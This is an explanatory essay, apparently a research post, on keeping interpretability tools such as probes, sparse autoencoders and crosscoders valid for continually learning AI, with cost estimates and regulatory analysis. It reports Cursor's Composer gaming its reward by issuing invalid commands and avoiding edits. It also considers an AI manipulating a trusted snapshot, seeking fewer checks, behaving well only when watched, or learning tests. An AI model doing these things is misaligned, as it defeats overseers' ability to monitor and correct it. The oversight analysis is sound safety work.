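The properties were also easy to test, because researchers can collect thousands of harmful requests or false statements with reliable labels and check a probe against them after every update. For a property such as an intention to deceive, an operator could still easily find harmless prompts and use them to keep the false-positive rate on target indefinitely, but it would be much harder to check whether the probe still caught any deception. Even well-maintained probes cover only the properties that someone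 chose in advance.

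## What learning does to a dictionary of features

Researchers use feature dictionaries to find concepts that no probe covers. Continued learning affects a dictionary in more ways than a probe, because features can not only move but also appear, fade, split, merge or take on new uses. The evidence comes from comparing checkpoints of language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

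A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder scores every feature in the dictionary against a pattern of activity, and the decoder tries to rebuild the pattern from the few features with the highest scores. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use this version:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the model's activity, *z* is the list of feature strengths, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activity. *E* and *D* are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and *b* and *c* are constant offsets. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

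Suppose a network has two units and a dictionary of three features: "river" at (1, 0), "money" at (0, 1) and "flood insurance" at (0.6, 0.8). If the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the activity (1.2, 1.6) gives "river" a score of 1.2, "money" 1.6 and "flood insurance" 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. With *k* = 1, the decoder keeps only "flood insurance" and returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the original activity exactly.

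After training, a person or another language model names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Training rewards only good reconstruction, and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity. With *k* = 2, a dictionary with no entry for flood insurance could combine 1.2 of "river" with 1.6 of "money" to reconstruct (1.2, 1.6) just as well.

### Why separately fitted dictionaries don't match

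The obvious way to find out what a model has learned from an update is to fit one dictionary before it and another after it, and compare them. The features are in no particular order, so researchers first have to pair them by the similarity of their directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how well this works when the model hasn't changed. They fitted dictionaries to the same model and text, varying only the random initialization.

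In one comparison, a feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Two dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So comparing the dictionaries of two checkpoints might suggest that most features had been replaced, even if the model had learned nothing between them.

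The mismatch may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 dictionaries to one layer of GPT-2 and matched their features by a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, though most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Those that rarely recurred mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them barely harmed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. As a group, these features occupied much the same region of activity space in each dictionary, so the dictionaries seem to divide that region in different ways.

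An auditor could therefore fit several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur. This might discard a concept that a model had just learned and rarely used, along with the word fragments, because the unstable features were also rarer. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones.

Paulo and Belrose point out that one feature in a small dictionary may correspond to several more specific features in a larger one. A concept can therefore appear to split because the new dictionary is larger, even if the network represents the concept as it did before.

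### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, run the same text through every checkpoint and compute

*f* = *σ*(Σₜ *E*ₜ*x*ₜ + *c*)

*x̂*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *b*ₜ

where *t* numbers the checkpoints, *x*ₜ is the activity at checkpoint *t*, and *σ* sets weak scores to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, but they all share the list of feature strengths, *f*. Feature 500 is therefore the same entry at every checkpoint, even if its direction changes.

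Training minimizes the total reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's strength and with the length of its direction at each checkpoint, called the decoder norm. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activity at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder norm there to nearly zero. A feature with the directions (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 1) at three checkpoints has decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it was absent at first, then emerged and grew stronger. The cosine between its last two directions is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so its direction also turned by about 37 degrees.

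To compare two checkpoints, researchers often divide a feature's decoder norm at the later checkpoint by the sum of its norms at both. If the norm rises from 0.5 to 1, the result is 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, while 0 or 1 means it seems to exist at only one of them.

The memory and computation needed grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The method also requires all the checkpoints before fitting, so adding another means fitting again. Unless the new fit starts from the old one, it may produce a different list of features, which would again have to be matched to the old list.

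### Features that only seem new

A decoder norm of zero can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In a standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared unique to the chat model, which would suggest that chat training had created them. By the paper's criteria, most were not specific to the chat model.

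The penalty on length can make a shared feature seem unique to one model. Suppose a feature's true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its strength is 1, and the penalty is 0.2 times the length. The crosscoder minimizes (true length − fitted length)² + 0.2 × fitted length, which makes each fitted length 0.1 too short. The lengths become 0.9 and 0, so the feature seems to be missing from the base model. The crosscoder may also list one concept twice, with a separate entry for each model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that had identical directions but seemed unique to opposite models.

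To detect these mistakes, they took a feature's direction in the chat model, calculated the multiple of it that best accounts for the base model's activity, and divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing length. Most of the features that appeared unique to the chat model in this crosscoder passed the test, including one that activates when a user states something false.

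Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning changes so little of the activity that a crosscoder reconstructs it better by using its few active features for what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for differences between the models and trains that part to predict how the activity has changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also sets aside part of the dictionary for each model.

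Kassem and colleagues tested ten models that others had fine-tuned to hold a false belief, conceal a particular word or behave badly in some way. In each case, their method found features that changed the model's behavior when strengthened or weakened. It did about as well as an existing method that needs no dictionary, so its main contribution is making crosscoders usable for small updates.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their improved crosscoder still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to activate in different situations. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength for both models, so it can't represent well a feature that is active in one model and inactive in the other on the same text. Researchers can look for such changes with a frozen dictionary instead.

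### Fine-tuning mostly reuses old features

Galichin and colleagues fitted dictionaries to the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of activity that the dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5 percent when the input changed from ordinary text to conversations, and by only another 2 to 3 percent when the chat models replaced the base models. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the new kind of text, so the total overstates the effect of learning.

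One explanation would be that chat training hardly changes the activity. To check this, the researchers picked out the 13 to 17 percent of tokens on which the two versions' activity differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even on these tokens, the old dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activity with only 30 to 70 percent of the error that would come from substituting the base model's activity. But of the features active in either version, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both.

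Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate. They call this feature drift, but it is learning in the strict sense, as is most of the change that Duan measured. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, they identified the 64 features that most distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in each of the base and chat models, and only five were in both sets. Intervening on the chat model's features changed how often it refused requests, while intervening on the base model's features had much less effect. A label based on what the chat model's features did in the base model would have omitted their role in refusal.

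Good reconstruction by an old dictionary does not rule out new concepts. If the two-unit network had learned about flood insurance after researchers fitted a dictionary containing only "river" and "money", the dictionary would still reconstruct the activity perfectly. It would show two familiar features active together, and the researchers might conclude that nothing new had formed. Whether flood insurance is a new concept or a new combination of old ones may be partly a matter of definition. An overseer needs to know whether the network has learned something about flood insurance that nobody could infer from the labels "river" and "money".

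Fine-tuning on one subject seems to affect a limited set of features most. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change. The model's mathematical performance fell quickly when the researchers switched off the most affected features, but stayed strong when they switched off random ones.

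They could also partly predict which features would change. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without training it, and recorded which features responded most. Of the 100 features that responded most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. An auditor could use such a test to decide which labels to check first after an update, although three-quarters of the change lay outside the top 100.

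In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed their activity through a frozen dictionary. The raw activity barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 or above. The feature strengths changed much more, especially in late layers, where the cosine similarity fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference. In all four cases, fine-tuning also changed features unrelated to the task.

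Some of this contrast may come from the dictionary itself, which sets a feature to zero when its score is below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1, a score that falls from 1.02 to 0.98 switches the feature off, although the activity has hardly changed. A large change in which features are active therefore doesn't prove an equally large change in what the model represents.

### Pretraining adds and replaces features

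A network forms most of its concepts during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from random weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Most features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through. The features' directions before and after that step were nearly orthogonal, so a probe trained before then would have been useless afterwards.

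The features then became much steadier. Their directions turned gradually and at the end of training still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Most features that had emerged persisted through more than 60 percent of the checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7 percent of training. Features with more complex meanings tended to emerge later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100).

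Some features took over the role of others. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". In the smaller model, features that detected plural nouns appeared before features that marked where a phrase like "near the desk" ends. Three features then, in turn, contributed the most to the right answer. A label on the first of these three could have stayed correct while the feature lost its importance.

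New features also kept appearing after the model's scores had stopped improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form, and compared these effects across checkpoints. One early feature in Pythia-1B detected the letters "-ans" in any context, as in "vans". Later features detected broader groups, such as plural nouns for people.

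Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from near chance to above 90 percent in the first 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion. But the model was still learning in ways that its accuracy didn't show. Some features, including one for nouns formed from verbs (such as "reactions"), became important for the task only in this later period.

Features also appeared to merge. In the multilingual model BLOOM, many early features served a single language, such as one for the main verb of an English sentence. By the last checkpoint, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their most important features, although the overlap had dipped earlier in training. Arabic and Hindi shared less. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their labels are partly subjective and that features from early checkpoints are especially hard to interpret.

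The number of features that seem to appear and disappear depends on which checkpoints researchers include. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a language model's final activity into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features faded early. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02 percent.

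The unembedding matrix is the model's own readout, and He and colleagues found that it can lag behind the concepts it has to read. In Pythia, it reorganized between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. At step 512, a newly trained probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final activity whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model itself chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. A network can therefore represent something before its behavior shows it, though the lag mostly disappeared later in training and may be small in a mature system.

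### Keeping old labels and finding new concepts

Maintaining a dictionary seems practical for concepts that a system already has. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models from two families through repeated rounds of training on model-generated text. Dictionaries fitted before this training worked less and less well, but training the old dictionaries a little further restored most of the reconstruction quality. This takes less compute than starting again and may let each feature keep its place in the list.

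The labels did not recover as fully as the reconstruction. A probe that used every feature in the adapted dictionary worked well, but one that used only the few most informative features remained less accurate. The information was still there, but apparently spread over more features, so each label was less useful. Each series of models came from only one training run, and the result may not hold for other kinds of learning.

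Developers could also try to limit how much labeled features change. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats a frozen dictionary as a fixed coordinate system, measures how far each feature's strength departs from its value in the base model, and limits that change during continual learning. This could be more selective than Si and Qin's penalty on all activity in two stages of a network. But it would protect only features that the dictionary already contains, and a feature constrained too tightly might be unable to take on a useful new role.

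A label can also become outdated while its feature stays in place, as with the features involved in refusal. Overseers could check for this by comparing the texts that activate each feature most before and after an update. That comparison would not detect the change in Byrnes's demand curve example, where the system infers something different from the same feature. Bayazit and colleagues' estimates of each feature's effect on an answer might reveal such a change, but they require questions with known right and wrong answers, and someone would have to think of a question that the change affects.

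New concepts take more work to interpret because there is no old label to check. A crosscoder may add an entry for one, but people still have to work out what it stands for. Automatic labeling makes this faster, but Gerasimov and colleagues point to research in which it gave plausible explanations for features of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Bayazit and colleagues add that some concepts may not be describable in human language at all, and compare them to the unconventional strategies of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes raises the same problem with the salesperson's heuristics, and a better dictionary would not solve it.

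A continually learning system would create more or less of this work depending on what it learns. The fine-tuning results suggest that a system picking up a new habit or format would mostly reuse existing features, and that checking those features would be a large part of the work. The results are poor evidence about a system that works out a new field of science, because a model learns very little from 817 mathematics problems that it couldn't already represent. Pretraining is a closer comparison, even though it starts from random weights. New features kept forming during pretraining long after test scores had leveled off, so overseers who updated their dictionary only when performance changed could miss them.

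## What continuous re-analysis of a brain-like AGI would require

Nobody can yet measure how much work it would take to keep re-analyzing a brain-like AGI, because no such system exists and nobody seems to have kept an interpretation of a large network current through months of continual learning. We can still break the work into steps, several of which researchers have already tried on language models, and identify the quantities that determine whether it would be practical.

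### One round of re-analysis

Overseers would start by saving a checkpoint and running a fixed set of reference inputs through it and through the last checkpoint they analyzed. Comparing the internal activity of the two could reveal many of the changes that test scores alone would miss. Old probes' scores on prompts known to be harmless would show whether a threshold had shifted. The distances between the activity patterns for the reference inputs would show whether the code had done more than rotate. The old dictionary's reconstruction error would rise if the activity had moved into directions the dictionary doesn't cover, although a new concept built from two familiar features might not raise it.

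This would produce a list of suspected changes, probably too long for anyone to investigate in full. A sensible ranking would multiply the probability that an entry has changed by the harm a mistake about it could do. Suppose the feature for a brand of tire has a 50 percent chance of having changed, and a mistake about it would do 1 unit of harm. The feature for "my overseers are watching" has only a 2 percent chance of having changed, but a mistake about it would do 1,000 units. The expected harms are 0.5 and 20, so overseers should check the second feature first, even though it probably hasn't changed. Duan found that information available before an update helps predict which probes will degrade. The harm estimates would have to come from somebody's judgment.

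The next step is the easy repair of realigning old readouts and resetting their thresholds. If a probe then works again on labeled examples, its feature had probably only moved. Someone has to interpret the remaining features, which have changed in meaning or use or have no counterpart in the old dictionary.

Finally, the overseers have to decide whether the system may continue. If it has learned something harmful, they can limit what it is allowed to do, try to remove what it learned, or restore an earlier checkpoint. Removal is the least promising option. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can simply delete a harmful document that a system looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove the same information once a system has learned it into its weights. Restoring a checkpoint does work, but it discards everything the system has learned since. Losing a day's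 learning is a nuisance, but an operator who would lose a year's has a strong motive to decide that the problem wasn't so serious. This is a reason to check frequently, in addition to keeping labels accurate.

### Counting the hours

Interpretation is the expensive step, and a rough estimate of its cost is

hours of work per day = *N* × *c* × *t*

where *N* is the number of concepts in the world model, *c* is the share of them that changes each day in a way someone has to interpret, and *t* is the time each one takes. Suppose there are a million concepts, 1 percent of them change each day, and each takes five minutes. All three figures are invented. Then 10,000 concepts need attention each day, which takes 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. That is 104 people working eight hours a day, every day of the week. It would be a large team for one machine, but not an absurd one for a big company.

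Because the formula is a product, a tenfold error in any one figure changes the answer tenfold. Byrnes's imaginary world model has ten million nodes, which would mean 8,333 hours of analysis a day. Five minutes is surely too short to understand something like the charismatic salesperson's heuristics, and some of those might never be understood, however long they were studied.

*c* is the hardest figure to guess, partly because it depends on what counts as a change. If nine in ten of the changed concepts had only moved between cells, realignment would handle them and the load would fall to 83 hours. A system that learned ten times more slowly would reduce the load by the same amount. The animal recordings don't help estimate *c*, because they mostly measure movement between cells, which takes an interpreter the least work to handle.

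Automation could also reduce the human work. If a language model drafted all 10,000 labels and people checked a random 5 percent, they would review 500 labels a day. That would take about 42 hours of work, or about 4 if the system also changed ten times more slowly. But if 2 percent of the drafts were wrong, there would be 200 errors a day, and reviewers would see only about 10 of them. After 100 days the dictionary would contain about 19,000 wrong labels, unless later rounds corrected them. Wrong labels might also be hard to spot, because automatic labeling can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing.

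Speed and copying could also make the load much bigger. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. If 1 percent of concepts change per day of experience at human speed, re-analyzing a machine that fits ten such days into one would take about 8,000 hours of work a day. If a thousand copies each learn separately, overseers have a thousand world models to keep up with, rather than the one they would have if the copies pooled what they learn into a single set of weights. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?*, expects that there would be at least as many models that develop through use as there are users.

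Re-analyzing the world model is still easier than reading the system's thoughts as they occur. Byrnes considers having people or another AGI judge each thought, but dismisses this as unworkable. At ten thoughts a second, a machine running at human speed would have 864,000 a day, and he doubts that an equally capable AGI could judge them in real time even if it ran a thousand times faster. Re-analysis means looking at 10,000 changed entries instead, without having to finish one before the next thought arrives.

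### Pausing the system or checking a copy

With the invented figures, the team of 104 needs eight hours to analyze a day's learning. If the system runs for 24 hours and then pauses for eight, it runs 75 percent of the time, and a competitor that never pauses gets a third more running time from the same machine. That is a real disadvantage, though companies have survived larger ones. If there is ten times as much to analyze and the team is no bigger, the pause lasts 80 hours, the system runs 23 percent of the time, and the competitor gets more than four times as much running time. Whether Byrnes's worry about pausing is right therefore depends on numbers that nobody has.

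But overseers can analyze a saved checkpoint while the original system keeps running. Their conclusions will always describe an earlier state, however. If the analysis takes a week and the changes affect concepts at random, 6.8 percent of the concepts will have changed again by the time it is finished. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system could do in a week. It might be fine for a research assistant whose proposals people review, but reckless for a system that controls a power grid.

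### Learning in batches

One compromise is to freeze the system's weights while it gathers experience, update them in batches, and check each new version before it goes into use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, this training made the model's edits 2.28 percent more likely to survive in the user's code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

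The same account describes two problems that arose within such a cycle. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, the developers noticed that the share of responses containing an edit was falling, and they changed the reward. Both problems showed up in behavior that someone could count. The tests and monitoring that Jackson and colleagues describe also measure behavior, so they could catch a change in what the model represents only after it affected what the model does.

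If 1 percent of concepts changed each day, each batch would change about 2,100 of them, and 35 people would have to be at work around the clock to interpret those changes in the five hours before the next batch arrived.

Checking monthly instead of daily saves little time if changes strike concepts at random. After 30 days, 26 percent of the million concepts will have changed at least once, so a monthly round takes about 21,700 hours, compared with 25,000 for thirty daily rounds. If the same concepts keep changing, and all the changes happen within a group of 20,000, a monthly round takes at most 1,667 hours, because overseers only have to interpret the latest version of each concept. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues falls between these cases, with a quarter of the total change in 100 features. In either case, overseers who check monthly spend most of the month with labels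 that are partly out of date, unless the month's learning is held back until they have finished.

Holding back new weights would slow the system's learning. In Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra, a learner has to absorb matrices before eigenvectors make sense. A system with five-hour batches could read the chapter on matrices, wait for its new weights, and then go on to eigenvectors. With monthly batches, the textbook would take years. How much this matters depends on how much the system can do with notes in the meantime, which Byrnes and his commenter disagreed about.

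Small batches may also not add up to lasting learning. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with three people who train language models. According to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that two common training methods make a model lose general abilities after hundreds of very small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of Zyphra added that a base model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers train a new one. An interpreter would probably have to start again with each new base model. With the invented figures, a complete first analysis takes 83,000 hours, the same as 100 days of upkeep.

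### Limiting where the system can change

Si and Qin found that penalizing all movement of a network's representations makes it worse at learning new tasks. A narrower option is to freeze most of the system and let only one part learn. Transformer describes a Google design called Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens while the large core model stays frozen. The old probes and dictionary would stay valid for any part of the core that receives no input from the module, and re-analysis could concentrate on the module. But freezing the core's weights would limit the problem without removing it, because the core has to use what the module has stored, and doing so will change the core's activity, much as place cells can drift because of a signal from upstream.

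Confining learning to a small module would also make the system less brain-like, since on Byrnes's hypothesis nearly the whole cortex keeps learning. Such a design might never reach the abilities that make a brain-like AGI worth worrying about.

### An earlier self with a veto

For re-analysis, overseers can keep a frozen copy of the system, run the same inputs through the old and new versions, and compare them. Byrnes mentions a more ambitious use, in which overseers could periodically start up a snapshot of the AGI from a time when they trusted it and give it a veto over some of what the later version does. The snapshot would think as fast as the later version and start from nearly the same concepts, so it might notice things that people would miss.

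Byrnes thinks this is a reasonable idea, and maybe even a good one, but he has two objections. The later AGI might work out how to trick or manipulate the earlier one, since it would have learned more and would know its former self very well. Or the later AGI might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would be holding it back. Byrnes compares the snapshot to his own younger self, whom he calls a naïve baby. If people's 20-year-old selves could veto everything they did at 40, this would probably prevent some mistakes but also much of their growth.

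Drift strengthens the first objection. The snapshot can't directly read the later version's activity, because the snapshot's readouts fit the old neural code. Someone would have to realign the two codes, and realignment doesn't translate concepts that the snapshot never had. The later version could explain its plans in words instead, but the review would then rely on evidence produced by the system being reviewed.

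Replacing the snapshot every month with a newer version that it had approved would keep the judge better informed. But each snapshot would only judge a small change from itself, so a large change could be approved in small steps. Errors built up in the same way when Wilson and colleagues simulated a chain of daily realignments for a brain implant. Keeping the oldest snapshot as a second judge would help with that, although it would understand less of what it was judging every month.

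The idea looks best if the veto is narrow. A snapshot may be unable to evaluate a new theory of chemistry, but it could still object when the later version asks for fewer checks on itself or tries to alter its own training, because understanding these actions doesn't require much new knowledge. The later version could still persuade the snapshot to allow them, so the snapshot would make sense as an additional alarm for human overseers rather than as the final authority.

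### Competition and partial checks

Byrnes's argument about competition, which he repeats in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, assumes that overseers have to keep re-analyzing a constantly changing world model and that a careless firm skips this work. The argument is strong against complete re-analysis, because a firm that had to understand 10,000 changed concepts a day for every separately learning copy would be at a serious disadvantage.

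This argument is much weaker against targeted checks. Suppose that 2,000 of the million concepts concern deception, weapons, oversight or the system's own goals, and that they change no faster than the rest. Then 20 of them change each day. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person less than two hours a day. The firm could afford to spend five hours on each instead, which comes to 100 hours a day, or about 13 people, and it could do the work on a copy of the system. A competitor would gain very little by skipping these checks.

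Such a list contains only the concepts that someone thought to include, so it would miss a dangerous new one. Overseers could also check a random sample of each day's changes. If 1 percent of the 10,000 changed concepts were dangerous, a sample of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If only a single concept were dangerous, the chance would be 1 percent. Random sampling can therefore find widespread problems but would probably miss a single important one, which may be enough to make a trustworthy system untrustworthy. The check would also have to cover how the system uses its concepts, since its goals can change while its knowledge stays the same.

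So partial checks are affordable, but they can't support a claim that the system is safe because people understand it. Byrnes would presumably accept this, since he supports interpretability as one component of a plan. The competition argument is then more about how much assurance a firm can afford than about whether it can check anything.

Commercial pressure can also encourage checking. Cursor tests each new version before release because a bad update would annoy its customers within hours. But that incentive only covers faults that users notice. A firm gets no such feedback about a model that has learned to behave well only when it is being watched, which is the case where interpretation would matter most.

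### Do AI systems of late 2026 learn in use?

The leading general-purpose models still don't seem to learn continually after deployment. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a brain does. In March 2026 Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, wrote that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. In September Millidge still treated continual learning as unsolved. On November 24 Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that current models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive, even though GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics. None of these sources is a developer's statement about a particular model, but they agree, and some of the writers expect rapid progress.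 Developers release these models as frozen versions, so an interpretation stays valid until the next release.

Narrower products are updated more often than general-purpose models. Composer's weights change as often as every five hours. Cursor also makes Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, and reports that releasing a new version and gathering enough user responses to train the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours. Both models stay frozen between updates, so they still learn in discrete steps, though very short ones. All users contribute to a shared sequence of versions. The researchers Patel interviewed expect general-purpose models to follow, with new releases going from every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour. If they are right, there may never be a clear moment at which AI systems begin to learn continually, and the time available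 for checking each version would shrink.

Several groups are working on AI that learns continually. Besides Titans, Google has published an approach called Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to prevent forgetting. According to Transformer, the test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the lead author of Nested Learning doubted that the method was enough. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's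 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they reason that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. Such an agent would never reach a final state that someone could interpret once and for all.

In January 2026, Transformer reported Yejin Choi's warning at Davos that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid if models keep learning afterward. By November she had co-founded Noeri, which raised $110 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri offers companies specialized AIs that "keep learning from real work". Some of that learning consists of improving tools and skills around the model, so it is unclear how much of it will change the weights. But each customer would own AIs trained on its own data, so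 anyone who wanted to keep an interpretation of them current would have to track many diverging copies.

### Rules for a system that changes

Existing rules differ mainly in what triggers a new check. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers learning after release in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and Article 43 requires a new one after any substantial modification. Changes that result from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. According to The National Law Review, the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

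The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. In its guidance, the agency asks that the plan describe the changes, set out how they will be developed and tested, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program for reading X-rays every three months on images from new scanners, and to release each update only if the program still finds at least 90 percent of the tumors in a fixed set of test images.

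Approval in advance suits representational drift well, because the representations may change by any amount as long as performance stays within agreed limits. It also suits a narrow learner, whose manufacturer can say what the program is supposed to get better at. It doesn't suit a system that might learn anything, since nobody can list in advance the concepts it will form. A provider could write "the system will acquire new knowledge" into its plan, but a regulator who accepted that would be approving every possible change.

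California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they determine when a model has changed enough to require a new report. So they largely decide for themselves when a new report is due. This leaves limited room for argument when a model comes out in numbered versions, but if a model changes every five hours, a developer could decide in good faith that no single update was substantial, and the model could change a lot over many updates without a new report.

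Illinois's SB 315 instead requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers can't avoid a fixed date by making changes in small steps. But a year is a long time for a continual learner. In the invented example, where 1 percent of concepts change each day at random, 97 percent would have changed at least once between audits. The audits also cover developers, so they could at most establish that a company has a working process for re-analysis. That may be more useful than a finding about the model itself, which would soon be out of date.

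Wilf-Townsend sees further difficulties if models keep learning while people use them. The EU and California both use the amount of training computation to decide which models deserve the strictest rules, but that figure becomes less informative if a model gains abilities afterwards. An audit might correctly find that a model can't help build a biological weapon, and the model might then acquire that ability while working in a pharmaceutical laboratory. Rules that focus on companies and their procedures would also work less well, because the company no longer controls all the changes to its model. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a fair model to discriminate. The agent had no way of detecting the change they had caused, though the developer could have detected it. Monitoring each user's copy would help, but it would mean inspecting what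 the model had learned from that user's private affairs.

A measurement might be a better trigger for re-analysis than the date or the version number. A rule could require a developer to run a fixed set of reference inputs through the system at short intervals and to order a new analysis whenever the old probes or labels failed on them. Counting updates or training steps would not work, because Shire and Kim found that the amount of training is a poor guide to the damage. The developer shouldn't choose the reference inputs alone, and some of them would have to stay secret, because a system that learns from everything it encounters might otherwise learn the test.
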